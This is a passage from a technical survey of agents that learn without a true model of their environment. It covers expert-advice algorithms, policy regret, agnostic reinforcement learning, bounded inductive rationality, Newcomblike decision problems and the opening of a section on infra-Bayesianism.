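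It is also debatable whether a class that depends on a reflective oracle is natural. Different oracles give different classes, and not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues ask how central or unique reflective oracles are among the possible solutions. They also concede that it is hard to justify the critical assumption that all players share the same oracle. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two independently designed agents have no obvious reason to fill in missing probabilities or break ties in the same way.

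Wyeth and colleagues make a strong case that mutually consistent beliefs over a rich class of strategies can exist, which is the question Kalai and Lehrer asked. But their construction is of little use to a designer who needs an agent that runs on a real computer and performs well within a known time. The designer cannot tell when a limit-computable strategy's current answer is reliable, and the convergence theorems do not specify how many rounds the players need.

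Kosoy and Pathak point out that a learner cannot rely on a true model when its environment contains agents as powerful as itself. They note that the more common response is to make no assumption about the environment and require only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. They instead study robust bandits, whose hypotheses describe only part of the environment. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* also suggests partial models as a possible solution to the grain of truth problem.

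## Learners judged against rival policies instead of a true model

An *agnostic guarantee* holds without any assumptions about the environment. It ensures only that the learner does nearly as well as the best of N given rivals, which may be policies or forecasting methods. Researchers call these rivals *experts*, even if they perform poorly.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (1995) proves such a guarantee for predicting a sequence of bits from any source. The best possible learner makes more mistakes than the best expert, but the expected difference is only on the order of the square root of the number of mistakes that expert makes.

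### Exponential weights

In an example from *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* (2016), two experts advise Alice each day on the quickest route to work, and she has to choose whose advice to follow. A standard method for such problems is *exponential weights*, also known as Hedge. In each round, the learner follows each expert with a probability proportional to

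exp(η × the expert's total reward so far),

where η is a positive number called the learning rate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after each round the learner sees what every expert would have earned.

Bayes' rule is a special case. If the reward is the negative log loss, in natural logarithms, and η is 1, these probabilities are the posterior weights under a uniform prior. The log-loss bound for a Bayes mixture holds even if every model is false, so it is an agnostic guarantee.

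To bound the regret for rewards between 0 and 1, let W be the sum of exp(η × total reward) over all experts. W starts at N, and after T rounds it is at least exp(ηG), where G is the best expert's total reward. So ln W grows by at least ηG − ln N. In any single round, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, ln W grows by at most η times the learner's expected reward, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds and dividing by η gives

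regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), which gives a regret of at most √((T ln N)/2). For N = 1,000 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 186, or 0.019 per round. With a million experts, it rises only to 263.

No learner can do much better in general. Suppose a separate fair coin toss sets each expert's reward to 0 or 1 in each round. Every learner then earns 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest of 1,000 experts typically earns about 5,160.

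The guarantee holds even if the rewards depend on the learner's probabilities, as long as they do not depend on which expert the learner is about to draw. Suppose the environment always rewards the less likely of two actions, and the experts are "always left" and "always right". Over 10,000 rounds, neither expert can earn more than about 59 above the learner's total. The policy that would have earned 1 in every round is not among the experts, so the learner does not have to match it.

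A learner can predict well without a true model if one of its experts suits the data. When the blocks of heads and tails doubled in length, predictions based on Laplace's rule were wrong about a third of the time. On the same sequence, exponential weights makes at most about 760 mistakes on average in the first million tosses if one of its three experts always predicts the same side as the last toss. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* calls expert advice in a sense the stronger prediction strategy, because bounds for expert advice also imply bounds on expected loss in the Bayesian setting, with slightly larger constants.

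### Seeing only the chosen reward

A bandit learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. The EXP3 algorithm adapts exponential weights to this case by estimating the reward of every action. It divides the observed reward by the probability with which it took that action, and uses 0 as the estimate for every other action. If it takes an action with probability 0.1 and the action's reward is 0.5, the estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5.

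These estimates are correct on average but very noisy, so the learner needs more data. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound for EXP3 of √(7Tk ln k) over T rounds with k actions. For 1,000 actions, the bound falls to 0.1 per round after 4.8 million rounds. A learner that saw every reward would need about 345 rounds.

Kosoy and Pathak point out that this square-root dependence on the number of rivals makes the guarantee useless for large finite policy classes. For infinite classes, impossibility results are easy to prove.

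### Rivals judged on the wrong history

A driver's choice of route hardly affects the traffic, so yesterday's traffic also shows how long another route would have taken. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, De Farias and Megiddo contrast this driver with an airline, whose prices affect the prices it will face later. They call an environment *reactive* if it responds to what the agent does. Reinforcement learning deals with reactive environments, where the standard definition of regret can reward the wrong behaviour.

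In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player receives a reward of 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, but defecting always adds 0.25 to a player's reward in the current round. An expert that always defects therefore has the highest total reward on every history. A learner with low regret must defect almost all the time, even against an opponent that would have rewarded cooperation.

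Suppose the opponent plays the grim trigger strategy g(∞), which defects forever once the learner has defected. The learner defects from the start and earns 2,500.75 in 10,000 rounds. Its standard regret is zero, because the expert that always cooperates is scored against an opponent that is already defecting. If the learner had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 7,500.

Arora and colleagues define *policy regret* to capture this loss. Let rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the reward in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. Standard regret compares the learner with a fixed action y by adding up

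rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y),

which is the reward for switching to y in round t alone, after the learner's own earlier actions. Policy regret instead adds up

rₜ(y, …, y),

the reward for having played y from the beginning. The policy regret is the largest such total over all y, minus the learner's expected total. In the example it is 4,999.25.

The two quantities are equal if the environment ignores past actions. In a reactive environment, a learner can achieve low standard regret by causing its rivals to incur high losses. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the opponent always gives every action the maximum loss in the next round. By repeating that action, the algorithm keeps its standard regret bounded without learning to choose good actions.

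*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that low policy regret does not imply low standard regret. Its example is an opponent that plays tit for tat, copying the learner's last action. A learner who always cooperates earns 0.75 per round, which is better in the long run than always defecting, so the learner has zero policy regret. But the learner's standard regret is 0.25 per round, because defecting would have earned 1 each round if the opponent had not reacted.

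### Opponents that forget

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that punishes one first move forever, much like the environment with two unlabelled doors. Standard regret is again zero, because every action is equally bad after the wrong first move.

Temporary punishment can cause the same failure. Another of their opponents repeats EXP3's calculations and gives each action a loss equal to the probability EXP3 currently gives it. EXP3's probabilities become equal, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. If it had always taken the same action, the probability the opponent calculated for that action would have fallen, and the average loss would have gone to zero.

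Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result for opponents with bounded memory, whose response depends only on the current action and the last m actions. The learner divides time into batches of τ rounds and repeats one action throughout each batch. It then gives the batch's average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if it came from a single round. Actions from the previous batch can affect only the first m rounds of a new one. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

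τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ,

provided that τ is larger than m. With EXP3 and a suitable τ, this is of order T^(2/3).

Tit for tat has a memory of one action. With two actions, a million rounds and batches of 47 rounds, the bound is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. Since always defecting earns 0.5 per round less than always cooperating, the learner must cooperate in most rounds. The theorem does not cover g(∞), which never forgets a defection. Arora and colleagues note that bounded memory serves much the same purpose as conditions such as recoverability, which let an agent recover quickly from its mistakes.

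### Following one expert for longer

An expert may be a strategy instead of a fixed action. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo propose the Strategic Experts Algorithm, which follows one expert for a phase before choosing again. An expert's first phase lasts one round, its second lasts two, and so on. In phase i, the algorithm picks a random expert with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the expert that earned the highest average reward while the algorithm was following it.

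Longer phases let the learner see how the opponent reacts. Against tit for tat, defecting always earns more in a single round, but cooperating earns more over two. After a defection, cooperating for two rounds earns 0 and then 0.75, while defecting earns 0.25 each round. After cooperation, the two-round totals are 1.5 for cooperating and 1.25 for defecting. The advantage of cooperating grows with longer phases.

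De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. The first, which assumes nothing about the opponent, is that the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as what each expert earned in its own phases. This guarantee is weak, because an early mistake may have ruined all the later phases of a good expert. The second is that the algorithm matches what the best expert would have earned if followed exclusively. It requires the opponent to be *flexible*, meaning that an expert's average reward over the next s rounds approaches the same limit whatever happened before, with an expected error of at most a constant divided by s^τ, for some τ above 1/4.

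Tit for tat is flexible towards an expert that always cooperates, because the past affects at most one round. The strategy g(∞) is not, because the same expert earns 0.75 per round if the learner has never defected and 0 if it has. De Farias and Megiddo show that every algorithm needs some condition of this kind. In their example, an opponent in matching pennies plays randomly for s rounds, then plays predictably forever only if the learner's first s moves matched a secret code. One expert's moves happen to match the code. If s is 20, a learner without the code has about one chance in a million of choosing the right moves, and it gets only one attempt.

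De Farias and Megiddo's later paper replaces flexibility with a more modest measure of an expert's value, which is the highest average reward the expert can secure from any point onwards, whatever happened before. Against g(∞), the expert that always cooperates has a value of 0 and the one that always defects has a value of 0.25. The algorithm is then guaranteed only 0.25 per round, although a player that cooperated from the start would receive 0.75. De Farias and Megiddo defend the lower standard by arguing that in some environments every learning algorithm must make fatal mistakes.

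The later paper also gives rates of convergence. If the algorithm explores with probability 1/i in phase i, it explores only about 14 times in a million phases, and the number of phases needed for an error of ε grows exponentially with 1/ε. With a probability of 1/√i, it explores about 2,000 times, and the number of phases needed grows only polynomially. Doing all the exploration at the start gives the best bound, but the algorithm then cannot detect later changes in the environment.

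### Every program as an expert

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends this method to a class that includes every computable strategy. Its algorithm, Follow or Explore, gives each program a prior weight of 2^−length, as in Solomonoff's prior. At each step, it either tries a random program or adds a little random noise to the programs' estimated records and follows one that scores well. It leaves the chosen program in control for periods that gradually lengthen.

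New programs join the competition over time, so the algorithm considers only finitely many at any point. If the designer also limits each program's running time and lets the limit grow, the whole algorithm is computable, unlike AIXI. Its long-run average loss is then at most that of any strategy that runs within these limits, whether or not the environment is computable.

This guarantee again depends on how the experts perform on the history that actually occurred. In Poland and Hutter's example, one expert always prays and the other always curses. A single curse sends the learner to hell, where every action brings the maximum loss forever. The algorithm will eventually try cursing. After that, the praying expert does no better than the cursing one, so the algorithm satisfies its guarantee despite incurring the maximum loss at every step.

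Poland and Hutter show that their algorithm behaves optimally in the long run in a Markov decision process if some computable strategy can always reach an ideal sequence of states within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee can fail if the number of steps needed grows over time. For example, suppose a learner in hell at time t can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. The algorithm explores too often to finish praying, so with probability one it eventually stays in hell.

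The algorithm needs an enormous amount of data. The bound on its excess loss per round shrinks only as fast as T^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter can improve the exponent to nearly −1/3, but this increases another term in the bound, which grows with a power of 1/w, where w is the expert's prior weight. Under the original settings, a program of just 10 bits is not added to the pool of experts until period 2¹⁶⁰. Against tit for tat, every period lasts a single round until the 65,536th, so the algorithm cannot learn before then that cooperation leads to lower loss.

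Poland and Hutter concede that a good strategy of 500 bits would have a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. They also doubt that the algorithm would learn much faster than its bounds suggest, because it guards against the worst case by exploring often. After 10,000 periods it still explores 10% of the time.

Heavy exploration can nevertheless help. Poland and Hutter simulated the game of chicken, in which each player wants to defect while the other cooperates. Their expert algorithm learned to defect against any opponent that gives in after a fixed number of consecutive defections, however large, while AIXI did not learn this against stubborn opponents. But when the two played each other, AIXI learned faster and the expert algorithm settled for cooperating. Poland and Hutter conclude there may be no universally best balance between exploring and using what one has learned.

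### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Restarting the environment also lets the learner judge each rival policy on the history that policy produces. If the process returns to its starting conditions after H steps, the learner can run a policy for a whole episode and observe its total reward. The remaining difficulty is that there may be many policies to compare.

An agent that makes ten choices between two actions, and receives one of two observations between choices, has one possible observation history at its first choice, two at its second, four at its third, and so on up to 512 at its tenth. A deterministic policy specifies an action for each of these 1,023 histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. The natural logarithm of this number is only 709, so if the learner could see what every policy would have earned in each episode, exponential weights would reach an average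 regret of 0.1 after about 35,500 episodes, for total rewards between 0 and 1. But the learner sees only the result of the policy it ran, and there are too many weights for a straightforward program to list.

Li studies how many episodes a learner needs in this setting to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best in a class Π. The environment is an unknown Markov decision process whose state may include everything that has happened in the episode, so the setting assumes little beyond the process staying the same from episode to episode. A designer with a class of models can always turn it into a policy class of the same size by taking the best policy for each model, but can't generally turn a policy class into a model class.

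The simplest method for large classes is *importance sampling*. The learner acts completely at random, then evaluates each policy using only the episodes in which every action matched the one the policy would have chosen. With A actions, this happens about once in Aᴴ episodes, so the learner multiplies the rewards in those episodes by Aᴴ. The same data can be used to evaluate every policy, and the learner needs on the order of Aᴴ · ln|Π| / ε² episodes. For the class of all policies in the example and ε = 0.1, that is about 73 million episodes. With 20 steps instead of ten, it is about 8 × 10¹³.

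For some policy classes, no method can do much better in the worst case. The number of samples must be at least of order

min(Aᴴ, |Π|, |X|·A) / ε²,

where |X| is the number of states. The three terms correspond to acting at random, trying every policy, and learning about every state. Sample-efficient learning therefore requires further structure in the policies or the environment.

Li measures the structure of a policy class by its *spanning capacity*. This is the largest number of state–action pairs, across all deterministic environments, that policies in the class can reach at a single step. An adversary could place a reward at any one of these pairs, and each episode tests only one, so the learner needs roughly as many episodes as there are pairs.

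A huge policy class can have a small spanning capacity. Suppose there are ten steps with a million states each, and the class has one policy for each of the ten million states, which takes action 1 in that state and action 0 everywhere else. In a deterministic environment, always taking action 0 leads along one path through ten states. Each policy in the class follows this path unless it reaches the state where it takes action 1, where it leaves the path and then takes action 0 until the end. There are at most 11 different paths, so the spanning capacity is 11.

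If the learner has a simulator that it can restart from any state it has visited, the spanning capacity determines the worst-case number of samples, up to factors such as the episode length. Without such a simulator, a small capacity is not always enough, because Li constructs a class for which the number of episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial in the capacity. Learning becomes feasible again if the class also has what Li calls the *sunflower property*, which roughly means that each policy in the class departs from a small core of policies at only a few states.

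Some value-based methods can learn efficiently when a single well-chosen data distribution covers all the states that the policies in the class tend to visit. Li proves that, under this condition, an agnostic learner may still need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the episode length, even with a simulator that can start from any state.

Outside help often depends on the assumption that agnostic learning tries to avoid. Suppose the learner can ask a skilled demonstrator how much reward would follow each action. If the demonstrator's policy is in the policy class Π, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with ln|Π|, the number of actions and the episode length. Otherwise, the learner may need at least a constant times the spanning capacity in samples.

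Starting some episodes from a varied set of states is not enough in general either. Li obtains a positive result by combining such starts with a simulator, for environments in which each observation comes from exactly one of a small number of hidden states. The learner does not need to know which observations belong to which hidden state. All these results concern the number of samples needed, not computation. Kosoy and Pathak note that agnostic learning is often computationally intractable even in supervised problems where the realizable version is easy.

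Li's guarantees also hold only if the environment stays the same between episodes. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which an adversary can change the environment and regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. They avoid this result by comparing the learner with a maximin value instead.

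## Choosing actions without a true model: bounded inductive rationality

An agent sees only the reward of the action it takes, so it can stay wrong about the other actions forever, like the agent that never tried the better of two levers.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 note, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a $10 note, which gives a reward of 1. If it believes the $10 note gives nothing, it always takes the $5 note and never discovers its mistake.

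An agent can even reach the false belief by reasoning about itself. In LessWrong's *5 and 10*, the agent knows it always picks the larger amount. It supposes it will pick the 5, infers that the 5 must be the larger amount, and so picks it.

Better forecasting does not solve the problem. A *logical inductor*, for example, is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It sets them like prices in a market, so that no efficient program trading on a limited budget can make unlimited profits. Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that a trader in this market can bet that the agent would get nothing for taking the 10. The agent takes the 5, which cancels the bet, so the trader never loses money.

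*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) requires an agent to test promises of higher reward and follow those that prove reliable. It drops the requirement that the agent have correct beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

Their theory also addresses two other problems. In one, an agent chooses between a certain 0.6 and a bet on the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π that pays 1 or 0. Standard Bayesian theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. In the other, the *simplified adversarial offer*, one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent cannot both know the value of each option and take the better one, because the second option is worth 1 if the agent takes the first, and 0 if it takes the second.

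### Promises and tests

In each round t, the agent chooses one option from a finite set and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given. The agent also states an estimate eₜ of the reward it is about to receive.

A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The designer chooses the set of hypotheses, typically all *efficiently computable* ones, meaning programs that run within some time limit. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions with respect to this set.

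The first is that it must not overestimate its own reward. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds may be positive for a while, but its limit as T grows must not be above zero.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in every round where this happens. It can reject a hypothesis a finite number of times without giving a reason, but if the rejections never stop, it must have tested the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's *record* is

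Σ (rₜ − promised reward),

summed over the test rounds so far. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

These conditions rule out taking the 5 forever. One hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises 1. Every test of it pays exactly 1, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Because the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, so it takes the 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

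In the adversarial offer, a hypothesis that recommends the certain option and promises 0.5 is always accurate. Whenever the agent tests a rival that recommends the second option and promises 1, the agent receives 0 and the rival's record falls by 1. The agent learns to take the certain 0.5. The contradiction does not arise, because the agent does not need to know what reward the untaken option would have given.

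Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent cannot drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test, because this method fails when testing is biased. Suppose the agent can choose between payments of 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the larger payment, but the agent tests it only in odd rounds, where it earns 0.4. Another recommends the smallest payment above 0.5 if there is one, and the agent tests it only in even rounds, where it earns 0.6. The second earns more per test, although it would never earn more than the first in the same round. When hypotheses make promises, the first can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and the agent checks each promise against the reward in that round.

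### An auction among the hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it bids its promised reward or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

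Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over all rounds, while the average total allowance per round must go to zero. For example, hypothesis i can get an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n.

In the choice between the notes, suppose hypothesis A recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, and hypothesis B recommends the 10 and promises 1. A is first on the list and B second, so B's allowance is a quarter of A's. Suppose also that A wins the tie in the first round.

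| Round | A's balance | A's bid | B's balance | B's bid | Option taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 |

In round 5, B has saved enough to outbid A. It pays 0.52 and receives 1, so it can afford to bid the full 1 in round 6. From then on, it wins every auction and receives exactly what it pays.

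If the $10 note is counterfeit and pays nothing, B still wins in round 5, but its balance drops to 0.05. It has to save its allowance again and does not win until round 34. Its next wins come in round 249 and around round 1,840, with each interval about seven times as long as the one before. In each test, the agent forgoes the 0.5 it would have received for the $5 note, but its average loss per round goes to zero.

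The balances also explain why the agent does not overestimate. Whenever a winner's bid exceeds its reward, its balance falls by the difference, and no hypothesis can bid more than its balance. Total overestimation therefore cannot exceed the total allowance. With an unlimited list of hypotheses and the allowance above, this limit is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

A program can run this auction if it gives an allowance to only finitely many hypotheses at a time and gradually adds more. It needs more running time than the hypotheses, but only slightly more. Suppose an agent covered every hypothesis within some time limit and also ran within that limit. One of the hypotheses could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1 whenever the agent's estimate was lower. The agent would always reject this hypothesis without testing it, which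 violates the second condition. The argument applies whenever the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds.

### Guaranteed and random payments

The argument about the $10 note extends to payments that change over time. Suppose that in each round an efficient program can calculate a number Lₜ and identify an option that pays at least Lₜ if the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of the Lₜ. So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that can always walk away.

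A similar result holds for lotteries. Suppose an identifiable option gives random rewards, independently in each round, and an efficient program can calculate their averages. Then the agent earns at least those averages in the long run. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than the average. For a lottery with an average reward of 0.5, a hypothesis that promises 0.49 gains about 0.01 per test, so its record grows and the agent can't keep rejecting it.

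The payments do not have to be truly random. Oesterheld and colleagues call a sequence *pseudo-random* with mean μ if no rule that runs within a given time limit can select in advance an infinite set of rounds whose average payment differs from μ. The limit must be long enough to include the agent's own calculations, because the agent's method of choosing test rounds is one of these rules. Otherwise, the agent might happen to test a lottery only in rounds where the lottery pays badly.

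Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π or take a guaranteed payment that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If the digits are pseudo-random in this sense, which nobody has proved, the agent learns to bet when the payment is 0.3 and to take the payment when it is 0.6, so its average reward tends to 0.55. The theory does not determine how the agent should bet on the first such digit.

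### Agents that predict one another

Each hypothesis estimates only the reward for following its own recommendation, so it need not describe the other players or explain why an option yields that reward. The auction therefore produces an agent that meets both conditions for any sequence of rewards, including rewards that depend on another agent of the same kind. Each of these agents can be too complex to be among the other's hypotheses, and they need neither a grain of truth nor a shared reflective oracle.

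This freedom leaves many outcomes possible. A player's *pure maximin value* is the highest reward it can secure with a single fixed action, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, this value is 0.25, the reward for mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result that allows a wide range of outcomes. For any joint pattern of play that gives both players more than their pure maximin values, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as we like. Every such agent earns at least its pure maximin value in the long run, as long as its hypotheses include the simplest fixed rules.

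Two agents can therefore cooperate almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. Suppose both always estimate their reward as 0.6. In 96% of rounds they cooperate and test nothing. In the other 4%, one player tests an action and the other defects. Each player earns about 0.735 on average, so neither overestimates. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1, each test yields only 0.25 and lowers its record by 0.75, so the agents are entitled to keep rejecting it.

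That hypothesis would have received 1 in the other 96% of rounds, but the agents never test it there. The theorem thus relies on a carefully arranged schedule of tests, and it does not show that two agents built using the auction would learn to cooperate. The theorem also allows both agents to defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in 1%, because each then earns 0.255.

The guarantee is even weaker in matching pennies, where the pure maximin value is 0 because an opponent can always beat a player that shows the same side every time. A pair in which one player wins 90% of the rounds meets both conditions, even though the loser could average 0.5 by tossing a fair coin that the opponent cannot predict. With reflective oracles, players reached an approximate equilibrium in known repeated games, but Oesterheld and colleagues leave open when their agents' play converges to one.

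### When low regret means low reward

Agents with low regret must behave differently. In the adversarial offer, a deterministic agent that always takes the certain 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 per round, because the other option would have yielded 1. An agent can reduce this regret by randomizing if the environment can't predict its random draws. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomize in this way, but they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on it.

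*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* also uses a version of Newcomb's problem to argue that low regret can be the wrong goal. In the original problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent can also take a second box, which always contains a small sum. In the paper's version, p is the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. Taking one box pays 0.25 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more.

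An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because both boxes would have paid 1. An agent that always takes both earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because with p = 0 the two options pay the same. Minimizing regret therefore minimizes reward in this problem. A causal decision theorist would still take both boxes, since the agent's choice does not change what is already in them. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this controversy, but their agent learns to take one box because it counts only the rewards it actually receives.

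Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study how ordinary value-based learners behave in such problems. They define a *Newcomblike decision process*, a Markov decision process in which rewards and transitions can also depend directly on the agent's policy. In one of their examples, a self-driving car always drives cautiously, and once other drivers know this, they may cut in front of it more often. If the car instead chose a cautious or an aggressive style at random each day, other drivers would treat it the same on both kinds of day, and caution might look best.

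In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Taking both pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so always taking one box is best and earns 10. At any fixed p, however, taking both boxes pays 5 more on average. A learner that takes one box 90% of the time averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both. It therefore shifts towards taking both, which lowers p, and it ends up earning 5.

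A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given the environment's response to that policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if, in the long run, it chooses the actions it values most, and if its value estimates become accurate when its policy converges. If the learner converged to any other policy, some action would have a higher expected reward than one it was still taking. Its estimates would reflect this, so it would move away from that policy.

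The estimates for untaken actions become accurate only if the learner keeps exploring. Without exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions a policy takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box and always taking the $5 note.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In *Death in Damascus*, an agent chooses between two cities while Death, who can predict its policy but not its coin tosses, tries to go to the same one. Choosing each city with equal probability is both optimal and ratifiable. But a problem can have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. If an agent gets a reward of 2 when it and an opponent with the same policy both choose a, 1 when both choose b, and 0 otherwise, then always choosing b is ratifiable, even though always choosing a gives twice the reward.

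Bell and colleagues prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists if the agent can randomize and rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that there may be no ratifiable policy without randomization.

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may never reach it. A learner that takes its highest-valued action except when it explores, and explores less and less often, cannot settle on an even mixture, so it never converges in Death in Damascus. *Softmax* learners, whose probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its value, often converged in simulations of a variant of this problem if they reduced their randomness slowly. Yet Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which softmax learners move away from the only ratifiable policy. In a version of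 rock-paper-scissors where a loss gives a reward of −10 and a win gives 1, the simulated learners kept switching between actions. Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never converge.

These examples exaggerate the problem, because most real environments respond mainly to an agent's actions and only partly to its policy. Bell and colleagues expect practical methods to extend value-based learning, though they also mention learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) evaluate whole policies in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, and their agent takes one box.

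The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues also avoids getting stuck taking both boxes, but only if the predictor correctly predicts each choice, including the tests. If the predictor could predict only how often the agent takes one box, a rare test of taking both would yield 15 most of the time, and a hypothesis recommending it would win more auctions. As the agent took both boxes more often, taking one box would no longer reliably yield 10, so the theorem about guaranteed rewards would no longer ensure that the agent gets 10.

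### One decision at a time

The theory treats each decision separately, so it ignores the effect of an action on later rewards. Against tit for tat, an agent can predict the opponent's next move, because the opponent copies the agent's last move. One hypothesis always recommends defecting, and promises a reward of 1 if the opponent is about to cooperate and 0.25 if it is about to defect. Defecting always earns the promised reward, so the agent must earn on average at least what this hypothesis promises. This is possible only if the agent defects almost all the time. It then earns 0.25 per round, although it could earn 0.75 by always cooperating. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm, which follows each expert for longer and longer phases, does better here.

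Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different auction, in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions, could account for effects across rounds. It would need rules about who may take over a plan. Suppose a plan pays either 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a coin toss halfway through. The plan is worth 0.6 on average, so a hypothesis can afford to bid 0.6 for it. But if a rival can buy the plan for just over 0.6 after a good toss, the first bidder receives about 0.6 or 0.3, an average of 0.45, and can no longer afford to bid 0.6.

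The theory also doesn't limit how long learning can take. An agent that chooses badly for its first billion rounds can still meet both conditions, since they concern only the limit. In the auction, the waiting time depends heavily on the allowance. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate 0.5. With 1/(√n·i²), it needs only about 660 rounds, but the bound on total overestimation after a million rounds rises from 24 to about 3,290.

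The requirement to test is most dangerous when one mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent receives 0.5 per round until it presses a button, and 0 forever afterwards. One hypothesis always recommends pressing the button and promises a reward of 1. If the agent never pressed it, the agent would keep receiving 0.5, so its estimates could not stay near 1 without overestimating. It would therefore reject the hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it. So any agent that meets both conditions must eventually press the button, after which it can keep meeting them by estimating 0.

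*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies such traps as the central difficulty of learning by acting when there are countably many possible environments. It shows that one policy can reach the best long-run average reward in each of them if they are all *value-stable*, which roughly means that the agent can still reach this average after a mistake. But this result again assumes that the true environment is one of these environments.

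## Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

A hypothesis can be true even if it describes only part of the environment. For example, "every second bit is 0" may be true of a sequence whose other bits no program can predict. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of reinforcement learning, *infra-Bayesianism*, uses such hypotheses. Like a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses and a prior over them. But each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. One hypothesis on the list must still be true, but it can leave out whatever the agent cannot model.

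### Why a complete model may be out of reach

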